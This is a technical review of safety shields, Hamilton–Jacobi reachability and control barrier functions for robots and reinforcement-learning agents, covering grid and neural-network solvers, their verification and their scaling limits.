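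The collision rules reduced the collision rates of four trained agents from 1 to 4 percent down to zero. For an agent without access to the laser readings, the full set of rules reduced collisions from 78 percent of runs to about 1 percent, and some remained because there were obstacles between the beams. Kim and colleagues also trained agents with an automatically adjusted penalty, and these collided in 5 to 9 percent of runs. They call this method a marginal improvement over ordinary training, but their figures show no improvement.

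Kim and colleagues mark their own method as not running in real time when they compare shielding methods, and they name the time needed to find a safe alternative as an open problem. Their algorithm limits the optimiser's running time, but this doesn't solve the problem because the solver that takes over has no time limit.

When the rules are not realizable, engineers need to know why. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, look for a short sequence of environment moves that defeats every shield. In their example, the environment chooses a whole number $x$ in each step and the shield chooses a whole number $y$. Whenever $x$ is below 2, the next $y$ must be above 1, and whenever $x$ is at least 2, $y$ must be below $x$. If the environment plays 1 and then 2, the second $y$ must lie strictly between 1 and 2, and no whole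 number does. If fractions were allowed, the shield could always choose 1.5.

The program searches for such sequences of length 1, then 2, and so on. If it finds one, the rules are unrealizable, but finding none up to some length doesn't prove that a shield exists.

Rodríguez and colleagues can also translate the rules into ordinary temporal logic by replacing each comparison, such as $x<2$, with a yes-or-no variable. The translation must record which combinations of values the shield can still choose after each environment move. Three comparisons give eight combinations and 256 possible sets of combinations, though only three of these sets occur in the example. With $m$ comparisons there can be up to $2^{2^m}$ sets, so rules with many comparisons can become too large to translate.

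### Running the shield only where the policy is unproved

A trained agent usually acts safely without help, so most run-time checks change nothing. Corsi, Amir and colleagues measured this in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using Particle World, a simulation of an agent moving across a plane with obstacles. The shield changed 5 to 11 percent of actions, but checking every action made the agents 31 to 40 times slower.

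They therefore analyse the agent's neural network in advance to find out where it needs no shield. One program divides the possible inputs into regions and tests samples from each. A second program, Marabou, then tries to prove that the network acts safely everywhere in the regions that passed. Regions where either program finds an unsafe input remain under the shield. These regions numbered about 60,000 on average, too many to look up quickly, so a third program merges them into fewer, larger ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which adds computing time but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

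The table gives results for five agents in Particle World and five in Mapless Navigation, a more realistic robot task. Slowdowns are relative to the same agents without a shield.

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown, shield always on | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Slowdown, shield only where needed | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Share of steps with the shield on | 29 to 45% | 1 to 62% |
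| Run time saved | 41 to 65% | 21 to 71% |

One agent in Mapless Navigation used its shield in only 2 percent of steps but still took 1.8 times as long as it did without the shield. Most of the remaining delay probably came from looking up whether the current input was in an unproved region.

For each agent in Particle World, the proofs took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours on a computing cluster, while the other offline steps took minutes. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 16 neurons and 448 connections. Each proof requires solving an NP-complete problem, so the time could rise steeply for larger networks. Corsi and colleagues skipped the proofs for Mapless Navigation to save time, so those agents have only a probabilistic guarantee.

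The proofs also apply to only one network, so engineers have to repeat them if they retrain the agent even slightly, whereas an ordinary shield works with any agent. The method is therefore unsuitable for reducing the computation a shield needs during training, when the network changes constantly.

Compared with a shield that is always on, the method lowers the average computing time but slightly raises the maximum, because in an unproved region the agent has to wait for both the region lookup and the full check. If the full check takes longer than the step budget, the agent still exceeds the budget whenever the check runs.

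## Hamilton–Jacobi reachability on grids and with neural networks

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a *value function* offline, which gives the worst future safety margin from each state. Grid solvers can compute this function for systems with up to about six variables, and neural networks can approximate it for systems with more.

### The value function and its equation

An engineer first chooses a function $l(x)$ that measures how far a state $x$ is from failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. It is negative once the system has failed. The system moves according to $\dot x=f(x,u,w)$, where $u$ is the control input and $w$ is a disturbance, such as wind or a hostile aircraft. The value function is the smallest margin between the present time $t$ and a final time $T$ if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst:

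$$V(x,t)=\max_u\min_w\ \min_{\tau\in[t,T]} l(x(\tau)).$$

The controller can keep the system safe until $T$ exactly when $V(x,t)\ge 0$. The value function solves the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality,

$$\min\{\partial_tV+H,\ \ l-V\}=0,\qquad H=\max_u\min_w\ \nabla V\cdot f(x,u,w),$$

with $V(x,T)=l(x)$ at the final time, when nothing lies ahead any more.

The gradient $\nabla V$ shows how fast $V$ changes with each state variable, so $\nabla V\cdot f$ is the rate at which the motion changes $V$. The Hamiltonian $H$ is this rate when both sides play optimally. Adding $\partial_tV$, the rate of change due to the shrinking time horizon, gives the total rate of change along the trajectory. The other entry, $l-V$, cannot be negative because the worst margin from now on cannot exceed the current margin.

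Since the minimum of the two entries is zero, at least one of them is zero in every state. If $l-V$ is zero, the present is the most dangerous moment. If $l-V$ is positive, the most dangerous moment is still to come, and the value stays constant while the system moves toward it.

### A braking car

A car at distance $d$ from a wall drives toward it at speed $v$ and can brake at up to $a$. The margin is $l=d$. Under full braking the car travels another $v^2/(2a)$ before it stops, so with enough time left

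$$V=d-\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Substituting $V$ into the equation confirms this. The gradient is $(1,-v/a)$ and the state changes at the rate $(-v,u)$, so $\nabla V\cdot f=-v-uv/a$. This is largest for $u=-a$, where it equals zero. Since $V$ doesn't depend on time, $\partial_tV+H=0$, and $l-V=v^2/(2a)$ is never negative.

The safe set is therefore $d\ge v^2/(2a)$. A car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 40 metres from 20 m/s. If a wet road can reduce braking by up to 1 m/s², the worst case is 4 m/s², and the car needs 12.5 metres at 10 m/s.

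The final time matters too. The car needs two seconds to stop from 10 m/s and covers 7.5 metres in the first. With a one-second horizon, a distance of 8 metres would count as safe under the value function, although the car is certain to hit the wall shortly afterwards.

### Solving the equation on a grid

For most machines, the solution has no known closed form, so a program computes $V$ numerically at every point of a grid. It starts at the final time with $V=l$ and works backward in small steps. In each step it estimates the gradient at every point from the neighbouring points, computes $H$, updates $V$, and lowers it to $l$ wherever it exceeds $l$.

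Each time step requires a small amount of computation at every grid point. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps to keep the calculation stable, so halving the cell width multiplies the total computation by about $2^{n+1}$ for $n$ variables, which is 16 for three variables and 128 for six.

Suppose a computer updates a billion grid points per second and the computation needs 1,000 time steps. The 159-million-point grid that Wang and colleagues used for their five-variable model car would take under three minutes. A six-variable grid with 100 points per variable would take 12 days and 4 terabytes of memory, and a seven-variable grid would take three years.

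Published limits fit this estimate. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts the limit for using grids directly at five variables and mentions attempts at seven on very coarse grids, where numerical errors quickly accumulate. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, could compute grid solutions for comparison only up to five or six variables. Both papers give training times for neural networks but no run times for the grid solvers, so they don't show how many variables a problem must have before a network saves time. With three variables it probably saves none, because a grid with 100 points per variable has only a million points.

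### Getting more out of a grid

The largest reductions in computation come from splitting the system. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016) do this in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* for systems made of *self-contained subsystems*. Each subsystem's evolution depends only on its own variables, some of which it may share with other subsystems. Take a drone that must stay inside a box and whose three axes each have their own position, velocity and control. The drone is safe exactly when it is safe on each axis, so three two-variable grids can replace one six-variable grid. With 100 points per variable, this reduces the total from $10^{12}$ points to 30,000.

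This no longer holds if the axes draw on the same thrust, because escaping on two axes at once may take more thrust than the drone has. Disturbances also make the combined result inexact. Chen and colleagues prove that for such systems the error is on the cautious side. For instance, when the set describes which states can reach a goal, every state in it really can.

Analyzing a system in parts can give unsafe results when the parts aren't self-contained. Bansal and Tomlin study two aircraft that flee from a third. The usual shortcut is to compute the dangerous states for each pair of aircraft and combine them. This misses states in which escaping the pursuer means hitting the other fleeing aircraft, a problem that also arises when each ghost in Pac-Man is handled separately.

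A *warm start* begins with an earlier solution, or one from a coarse grid, instead of with $l$. It helps when the system has changed only slightly, for example through brake wear, and the engineer wants a value function that holds for unlimited time. If the starting values are too high, the solver lowers them to the correct ones, but stopping it too early leaves them unsafely high. If they are too low, the solver may converge to an overcautious solution, because the equation without a final time has more than one. A table with the same very low value at every point is also a solution, since its values don't vary and none exceeds the margin.

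Graphics processors speed up each time step by updating many points at once. This adds no error apart from rounding, but the table has to fit into the card's memory. A card with 24 gigabytes holds about six billion values, enough for 90 points per variable with five variables, or 42 with six. A hundredfold speed-up allows only one more variable with 100 points in the same computing time.

Hopf-type formulas give the value at a single state as the solution of an optimisation problem, so a program can compute values only where they are needed, without storing a table. The formulas require linear or similarly simple dynamics, and usually convexity. For other systems, engineers have to replace the dynamics with a linear approximation, which limits the accuracy of the answer. Feng and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method that trained networks on Hopf solutions.

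### Training a network on the equation

Bansal and Tomlin replaced the table with a neural network, which takes a state and a time as input and returns the value. Nobody has to supply correct values for training, because the equation itself shows where the network is wrong. Each training step has four parts:

1. The program draws about 65,000 random states, with times between the current start of the training range and $T$.
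2. It computes the network's value at each one, along with its exact derivatives with respect to time and state.
3. It inserts them into the equation. The amount by which the result differs from zero is called the *residual*.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to make the residuals smaller.

The loss for a sample is

$$\big|V_\theta(x,T)-l(x)\big|+\lambda\,\big|\min\{\partial_tV_\theta+H,\ l-V_\theta\}\big|,$$

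where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and the first term applies only to samples at the final time. Without that term, the network could satisfy the equation by returning the same very low value everywhere. Training begins at the final time and extends the range of times backward, since the value at any moment depends on what comes later.

The derivatives come from the network rather than from neighbouring grid points, so there is no grid to store. Bansal and Tomlin used three layers of 512 neurons, or roughly half a million weights, and each additional state variable adds only 512 weights. The neurons apply a sine function. A network that uses the more common ReLU function consists of flat pieces, and its derivatives jump from one piece to the next. In their tests, the average squared error of a ReLU network was at least ten times as large.

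Training the network on a pursuit between two aircraft took 16 hours with three variables, two for relative position and one for relative heading. The network misclassified 0.43 percent of the states by volume. The same pursuit in absolute coordinates has six variables, and training took 17 hours. Training took 20 hours for a pursuit with three aircraft, which has nine variables, and 25 hours for two cars passing a stranded vehicle, which has ten.

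The slow growth in these times doesn't show that the exponential growth has gone away. The six-variable pursuit is the three-variable one written differently. Samples also become sparser as variables are added. The program draws 6.5 billion samples over 100,000 training steps, which in ten dimensions is as dense as a grid with fewer than ten points per variable. The network can interpolate well between these samples only if the value function is fairly simple. Bansal and Tomlin don't expect their method to overcome the exponential growth in general, but they suggest that many robots have value functions with a simpler hidden structure.

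### Guidance from simulated trajectories

A network can have small residuals and still be far from the correct solution. Feng and colleagues showed this with a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling. The problem's three variables are height, speed and motor strength, and 26.2 percent of its states are safe. They trained an improved version of DeepReach that automatically satisfies the condition at the final time, but it still converged to a physically impossible solution that greatly overestimated the safe set.

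To fix this, they add labels from *model predictive control*, a technique that plans by simulating the near future. To label a state, the program simulates 100 random variations of a control sequence, keeps the one with the largest worst-case margin, and repeats this ten times. The controller can achieve the margin found this way, so apart from simulation errors, the label is never too high. Because the labels are noisy over long horizons, the program simulates only short stretches and uses the network's estimate for the time after that.

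The first three rows of the table show how much of the safe set remained after a statistical test described below, as a share of the whole state space. The last row shows how much remained of the set of states that can reach the goal, as a share of the true set. Training ran on one RTX 4090 graphics card.

| System | Variables | DeepReach | With guidance | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 3 | 0% | 24.6% | 0.05 → 0.1 h |
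| Model race car | 7 | 0% | 76.1% | 2.0 → 5.0 h |
| Quadrotor near a pillar | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% | 1.6 → 3.0 h |
| Publisher and subscribers | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% | 1.3 → 2.8 h |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the computation required depends mainly on the difficulty of the problem, not on the number of variables. The race car supports this, since it took longer than the two larger systems. The 40-variable system is weaker evidence because one "publisher" variable influences 39 others, which don't affect one another, so the problem splits into small parts. Feng and colleagues also know the true answer because of this split. Success on this system is little evidence that the method would work on 40 variables that all interact.

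The race car's network computed a safe control in about 2 milliseconds, compared with 39 milliseconds for planning by simulation, so only the network would fit into a 20-millisecond step. In 30 test runs, a controller without a filter always crashed, after 36 metres on average. With the filter, it never crashed and drove an average of 187 metres in each 25-second run.

The method assumes no disturbances. In *MADR*, Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues (2025) add to the simulations an opponent that chooses the worst disturbance according to the current network. Tasks with a goal pose a different problem. According to *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026), which deals with spacecraft docking, the equation for reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles gives almost no training signal far from the boundary, so plain DeepReach converges slowly and often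 inaccurately.

### Reinforcement learning and the trouble with discounting

Reinforcement learning needs only a simulator, because it updates the value of a state from the value of the next one. Written in discrete steps, with $x'$ for the next state, the equation for unlimited time becomes

$$V(x)=\min\{l(x),\ \max_u\min_w V(x')\}.$$

Repeated updates need not lead to the right answer, since very low constant values solve this equation as well. Fisac and colleagues proposed a discounted version in 2019:

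$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\,l(x)+\gamma\min\{l(x),\ \max_u\min_w V(x')\}.$$

Each update is now a *contraction*, meaning that it multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma < 1$, so the values converge to a single solution.

The discount also changes the solution. Suppose a system has a margin of 5 for the next ten steps and then unavoidably fails, with a margin of −1. The true value is −1, but the discounted value is $5-6\gamma^{10}$. For $\gamma=0.9$ this is 2.9, so the system would be classified as safe. For $\gamma=0.99$ it is −0.4, so the system would be correctly classified as unsafe, but each update then removes only one percent of the error.

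Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, obtain a contraction without a discount. They divide time into slices and compute them backward, so the following slice $V_{\text{next}}$ is already known. The value in the current slice solves

$$V(x)=\min\{l(x),\ (1-\beta)V_{\text{next}}(x)+\beta\max_u V(x+f(x,u)\,\Delta s)\},\qquad \beta=\frac{\Delta t}{\Delta t+\Delta s},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between slices and $\Delta s$ is the time step used to estimate the effect of the motion. With equal steps, $\beta$ is one half and ten updates reduce the error about a thousandfold. Lee and colleagues prove that the result approaches the true value function as both steps shrink to zero. The proof applies to exact computation, however, while in practice a network approximates each slice, and the method leaves out disturbances.

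On the vertical drone, only 0.06 percent of the states that Lee and colleagues' network classified as safe led to failure, compared with 1.4 percent for DeepReach with guidance and 81 percent without it. On the 40-variable system, guided DeepReach had the lower rate, at 0.25 percent against 3.0 percent. But Lee and colleagues also compared the boundary of the learned set with the true one on 100 two-dimensional slices. Guided DeepReach produced the wrong number of boundary curves on 72 slices and no boundary at all on 9, while their own network produced the wrong number on 27 and always produced a boundary. These errors barely affect average error rates because the slices take up so little of a 40-dimensional space, but they matter for a filter, which intervenes mostly at the boundary.

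The results also depend on training settings. Lee and colleagues tried different learning rates on the 40-variable system and measured the overlap between the set DeepReach predicted and the states its controller handled successfully. The overlap averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.48, so some runs nearly succeeded and others failed completely.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) uses no derivatives. In many machines the inputs enter the dynamics linearly, so the safest action sets each input to one of its limits, as when the car brakes fully. The program tries both limits of each input, compares the values of the resulting states, and trains a second network to imitate the better choice. It does the same for the disturbance. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the controller, the disturbance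 and the value function all change at once, which often makes training unstable.

They tested this on the two cars at the stranded vehicle, with a horizon of eight seconds. Starting from typical traffic situations, the new controller succeeded in 99.7 percent of runs, compared with 2.5 percent for guided DeepReach and 3.5 percent for a reinforcement-learning method. Training took one hour instead of five or six, mainly because of a faster software framework. On a publisher system with 80 variables, the new method and guided DeepReach both had a false-positive rate of 2.1 percent, compared with 26 percent for the reinforcement-learning method. The new method doesn't converge to the exact solution because it restricts the inputs to their limits, and in discrete time the best action may lie in between.

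### Making the network err on the safe side

DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally, although only overestimates of the value can let the system into an unsafe state. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the network to stay below the true value. Under optimal play, the true value stays constant until the worst moment. ConDR's loss instead requires the value to rise by at least $\epsilon$ per second, so it has to start lower. The paper proves that the exact solution of this altered problem is never above the true value, and is at most $\epsilon$ times the remaining time below it. With $\epsilon=0.02$ and a one-second horizon, this lowers the safety margin in the aircraft pursuit problem by at most 0.02, compared with a collision radius of 0.25.

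The loss needs another term to keep the network from being too cautious. When Givens and colleagues trained with only the one-sided penalty, the network classified every state as unsafe. The aircraft collided in 35 percent of runs, about twice as often as with no filter, probably because the filter kept overriding the pilot with meaningless commands.

The full method computed a value at or below the true one in 96 percent of states in the three-variable pursuit, compared with 66 percent for DeepReach. Givens and colleagues then started the aircraft in states that a grid solution had shown to be safe, so a correct filter should have prevented every collision.

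| Pursuit | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, simple pursuer | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| 3 variables, trained pursuer | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 6 variables, simple pursuer | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| 6 variables, trained pursuer | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |

The margin also protects against errors in the model. When Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the model assumed, the collision rate stayed about the same until the relative change in speed reached roughly $\epsilon$.

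### Proofs, statistical bounds and test runs

Training a network doesn't by itself provide a guarantee. DeepReach had none when first published, and Bansal and Tomlin say that its inevitable prediction errors make one hard to give. Good test results, like those of the ConDR filter, don't provide one either.

A safety proof has to cover every state, and Givens and colleagues show how to derive one from a bound on the residual. If the learned value never exceeds the present margin, and the residual never exceeds $\delta$ in the dangerous direction, then the learned value is at most $\delta T$ too high. The filter is therefore safe if it treats every state with a learned value of up to $\delta T$ as unsafe.

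The condition has to hold at every point, which sampling cannot establish. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) describes a method that checks it with a logic solver. The solver either proves the bound or returns a state that violates it, which is then used for further training. In one example, the solver proved a bound of 0.3 and found a counterexample to 0.27 within 22 seconds. After more training, it proved 0.243. If the margin were in metres and the horizon one second, this bound would require an extra 24 centimetres of clearance around every obstacle. The method may also never finish, because no algorithm can decide all questions of this kind about nonlinear functions.

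Statistical bounds are much cheaper. The usual method comes from Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. The program draws random states that the network calls safe, simulates the learned controller from each and counts the failures. If there are too many, it raises the threshold above which a state counts as safe. In the simplest case none of $N$ samples fails. If a share $\epsilon$ or more of the states were unsafe, this would happen with a probability of at most $(1-\epsilon)^N$. To push that probability below $\beta$, one needs

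$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{-\ln(1-\epsilon)}.$$

| Unsafe share, at most | Chance of a misleading sample | Samples needed, all safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 688 |
| 1% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2,292 |
| 0.1% | 10⁻¹⁶ | 36,823 |
| 0.0001% | 10⁻¹⁶ | about 37 million |

Raising the confidence requires few extra samples, but reducing the unsafe share requires many more. The number of variables doesn't appear in the formula, so the method works for 40 variables as well as for three. The 2025 results with guidance use the values in the third row, and the gradient-free method of 2026 uses those in the second. By that test, the gradient-free method could verify 3.8 percent of all states for the two cars. Its controller succeeded from 5.3 percent, because no controller could succeed from most random starting states. The test verified no states for guided DeepReach or the reinforcement-learning method.

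Givens and colleagues applied the same kind of statistics to the residual. They sorted 200,000 samples by the size of the violation and set $\delta$ to the violation at rank 198,137, slightly past the 99th percentile to allow for chance. With 99.9 percent confidence, the residual stays within $\delta$ on 99 percent of the domain. For the quadrotor, $\delta$ was 0.158, nearly as large as its radius of 0.17 metres. The violation on the remaining one percent can be of any size, so this does not satisfy the condition for the proof.

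A bound of 0.1 percent applies to a state drawn at random from the learned safe set. Real machines don't visit states at random, and a filter lets them approach the boundary, where a network's errors matter most. The bound also covers only one start. If 0.1 percent of the set were unsafe, 1,000 independent random starts would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one unsafe state. If the simulation includes an opponent, its behavior is usually learned, and a stronger opponent might cause failures that the simulation missed.

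Finally, the bound holds only up to the time horizon, which was about one second for most of the systems tested here. Feng, Qiu and Bansal note that value functions for pure safety problems usually stop changing after a short time, which is plausible for an agile drone. For a car like the one in the braking example, a one-second test would wrongly pass a state 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s.

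## Finding a valid control barrier function for a system with many variables

A Hamilton–Jacobi value function describes the largest possible safe set, whereas a control barrier function can describe a smaller one with a simpler boundary. This makes barrier functions attractive for systems with too many variables for a grid, but an engineer still has to find one and prove it is valid.

### The barrier condition

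In many machines, the input enters the equations of motion linearly:

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)\,u.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the rate at which the state changes when the input is zero, as when a car rolls on without braking, and $g(x)$ is the effect of each unit of input. A function $h$ that is negative in every unsafe state is a control barrier function if every state with $h(x)\ge 0$ satisfies

$$\max_{u\in\mathcal U}\big[\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x)+\nabla h(x)\cdot g(x)\,u\big]\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)),$$

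where $\mathcal U$ contains the inputs that the machine can produce. The first term in the brackets is the rate at which $h$ changes without any input, and the second is what the input adds. The increasing function $\alpha$, with $\alpha(0)=0$, limits how fast $h$ may fall. With $\alpha(h)=2h$, for instance, $h$ may fall by up to 6 per second where it equals 3, but only by 0.2 per second where it equals 0.1. On the boundary it may not fall at all, so the system can't leave the set.

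While the machine runs, the current state is known, so the condition becomes a single linear inequality for the input. The maximum is easy to compute for any one state, because it occurs with each input at one of its limits. Checking that the inequality holds in every state of the set takes far more computation. An engineer who checked it point by point would need the same enormous grid as before, and would still have to rule out violations between the points.

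### When the brakes are too weak

For a car that must not hit a wall, the obvious candidate for a barrier function is the distance $d$ to the wall. Its rate of change is $-v$, where $v$ is the car's speed, and this doesn't include braking, which affects the distance only by changing the speed. The distance therefore has *relative degree* two, meaning that the input first appears in its second derivative. The usual remedy is to require $v\le\gamma d$ for some positive constant $\gamma$, and to apply the barrier condition to $\gamma d-v$ instead. If the car slows down at a rate $b$, this function changes at the rate $b-\gamma v$. It must not decrease on the boundary, where $v=\gamma d$, so the car has to brake there at a rate of at least $\gamma v$.

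With unlimited braking, this works for any $\gamma$. It fails above 5 m/s if the car can brake at no more than 5 m/s² and $\gamma$ is 1 per second. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres from the wall, still counts as safe, but the condition requires 20 m/s² of braking and the car needs 40 metres to stop.

A smaller $\gamma$ solves the problem but makes the filter more cautious than necessary. If the top speed is 20 m/s, a $\gamma$ of 0.25 never requires braking harder than 5 m/s². But the filter then keeps the car at least 80 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, twice its stopping distance, and 40 metres away at 10 m/s, four times its stopping distance. The value function $d-v^2/(2a)$ from the braking example satisfies the barrier condition without this extra distance, but there is usually no such formula for a machine with a dozen variables.

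A valid barrier function does not guarantee that every state variable stays bounded. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) studies the variables that remain when the relative degree is lower than the number of state variables. It shows that a filter can keep $h$ non-negative forever and still make these variables grow without limit, even when they would have stayed bounded without the filter. For example, a filter that only keeps a pole-balancing cart on its rails may let the pole fall. The paper gives conditions that prevent such growth, but they assume unlimited inputs.

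### Replacing "non-negative" by "a sum of squares"

If $f$, $g$ and $h$ are polynomials and the engineer has chosen a polynomial controller, the barrier condition requires a certain polynomial to be non-negative on the set. Checking non-negativity exactly is NP-hard, even on the whole space and for polynomials of degree four. To see why, take positive whole numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ with total $A$ and consider

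$$p(x)=\Big(\sum_i a_ix_i\Big)^2+\sum_i\,(x_i^2-1)^2-\frac{1}{(1+A)^2}.$$

The second sum is zero only if every $x_i$ is 1 or −1. The first is then zero only if the numbers marked 1 have the same total as those marked −1. If such a split exists, $p$ is negative at the corresponding point. Otherwise, the two sums together never fall below $1/(1+A)^2$, so $p$ is never negative. A fast test for non-negativity would therefore solve the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals.

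Engineers avoid this difficulty by asking for more than they need. A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials can't be negative. For example, $x^2-4x+5=(x-2)^2+1$. To find the squares, a program writes the polynomial as

$$p(x)=z(x)^\top Q\,z(x),$$

where $z$ lists all products of the variables up to half the degree of $p$, and $Q$ is a symmetric matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such $Q$ has no negative eigenvalues. In the example, $z=(1,x)$ and $Q$ has the rows $(5,-2)$ and $(-2,1)$.

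The search for $Q$ is a *semidefinite program*, a convex optimisation problem over matrices, so a solver can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (2025) uses this formulation to design barrier functions.

With $n$ variables and degree $2k$, the matrix has $\binom{n+k}{k}$ rows. The program must also match every coefficient of $p$, and a standard interior-point solver stores a second matrix with one row and one column per coefficient. The last column of the table below assumes eight bytes per matrix entry.

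| Variables | Degree | Rows of $Q$ | Coefficients | Solver's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 66 | 1,001 | 8 MB |
| 10 | 8 | 1,001 | 43,758 | 15 GB |
| 20 | 8 | 10,626 | 3,108,105 | 77 TB |

At a fixed degree, this growth is polynomial. Going from 10 to 20 variables multiplies the number of rows at degree 8 by about 11, whereas a grid with 100 values per variable would become $10^{20}$ times larger. The solver still runs out of memory quickly unless the polynomials have a structure that lets it leave out most of the entries.

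A low degree keeps the program small but may be too low to give a valid barrier function. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) mention a two-variable test system, Darboux, for which earlier work reported no barrier function of this type below degree 6. Some non-negative polynomials, such as $x^4y^2+x^2y^4-3x^2y^2+1$, aren't sums of squares, so the function may be valid even if the solver finds no solution. If the equations of motion contain sines or exponentials, the engineer has to approximate them by polynomials and account for the error.

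Finding $h$ is harder than checking a given one. The condition only has to hold where $h\ge0$, so the program looks for a second polynomial $s$, itself a sum of squares, such that

$$\nabla h\cdot(f+g\,k)+\alpha(h)-s\,h$$

is also a sum of squares, where $k(x)$ is a controller that respects the input limits. Wherever $h\ge0$, the term $s\,h$ is non-negative, so the barrier condition holds. But if $h$, $s$ and $k$ are all unknown, the expression contains products of unknowns and the problem is no longer convex.

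*Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi et al., 2026) addresses a closely related problem by alternating between two steps. The first step fixes the function that describes the set and searches for the controller and the multipliers. The second fixes the controller and multipliers and searches for a function that describes a larger set. Each step is manageable, but the method needs a small valid set to start from and may stop at a local optimum.

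### Training a network instead

A neural network can represent functions that no low-degree polynomial can, and it doesn't require polynomial dynamics. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, train one by minimising

$$\lambda_c\,\mathcal L_c+\lambda_f\,\mathcal L_f+\lambda_B\,\mathcal L_B$$

over a set of sample states. The first term penalises the network for a negative value in a safe sample or a positive one in an unsafe sample. For the second, a small quadratic program looks for an input that satisfies the barrier condition in each sample, and the loss grows with the amount by which it has to relax the condition. The third term makes the finished network easier to verify. The weights $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms.

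As with learned value functions, a low loss on samples does not prove that the barrier function is valid, so a separate program checks the whole boundary. If the program finds a state that violates the condition, Zhang and colleagues add that state to the samples and continue training.

Their check relies on the structure of ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise returns zero. Among states that switch on the same neurons, the whole network is a linear function with a constant gradient. The network therefore divides the state space into regions with flat sides. With 32 neurons there could be up to 4.3 billion patterns of active neurons, but the check needs only the regions that contain part of the boundary, where the network's value is zero. It has four steps:

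1. The program draws a line from a safe sample to an unsafe one and finds a region on it that contains part of the boundary.
2. It switches one neuron at a time and uses a linear program to test whether the resulting neighbour exists and also touches the boundary. It repeats this until it finds no new regions.
3. In each region, it checks that no unsafe state has a non-negative value, and that every boundary point has an input that keeps the system from leaving the set.
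4. It repeats the second of these checks where regions meet, since the gradient jumps there.

The table shows some of the running times in seconds. The last column gives the time for an exact method from 2023.

| System | Variables | Layers × neurons | Boundary regions | SEEV | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 2 × 512 | 15 | 3.3 | 631 |
| Aircraft avoiding a tree | 3 | 1 × 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 | 207 |
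| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 4 × 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 | 299 |
| Eight-variable benchmark | 8 | 4 × 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 | over 3 hours |

The number of variables alone doesn't determine these times. When both networks had two layers of eight neurons, the eight-variable network had 73 boundary regions and took half a second, while the spacecraft network had 2,200 and took about 10 seconds.

The third loss term reduces the number of regions by penalising the network when nearby boundary points activate different neurons. For a spacecraft network with four layers of eight neurons, it lowered the count from 6,371 to 627, and the network still covered about 99 percent of the safe region. With two layers of 16 neurons, verification timed out unless training included this term. Even with the term at its strongest, that network had 13,930 boundary regions, about 33 times the 418 in a network with two layers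 of eight.

### Newer checks and their limits

The 2023 method checks every combination of regions that share a point, so ten such regions require checking 1,023 combinations. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking each region separately is enough for systems without an input, which in practice means that the controller is already fixed. The paper's condition is exact, so it can also prove that a network is invalid, as it did for seven of the 24 networks tested. Checking time still rose steeply with network size. On a system with six variables, two layers of 12 neurons took about 90 times as long to check as two layers of eight.

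Vertovec and colleagues replace the exact enumeration with bounds. They divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. For each simplex, their program computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its gradient and the equations of motion. If the bounds prove that the barrier condition holds, the program goes to the next simplex. If they prove a violation, it rejects the network. Otherwise, it cuts the simplex in two along its longest edge and checks each half.

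This method allows smooth neurons and accounts for the choice of input. On an older consumer graphics card, it verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, while a general-purpose logic solver timed out. For networks with two layers of 64 neurons, verification took between under two seconds and 36 minutes, depending on the system. The slowest check examined about three million simplices, although the test systems were small, such as a cart and pole with four variables.

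The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables, as it does for a grid. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar subdivision on graphics processors to verify functions that prove stability, and describes this growth as an unsolved problem for systems with very many variables.

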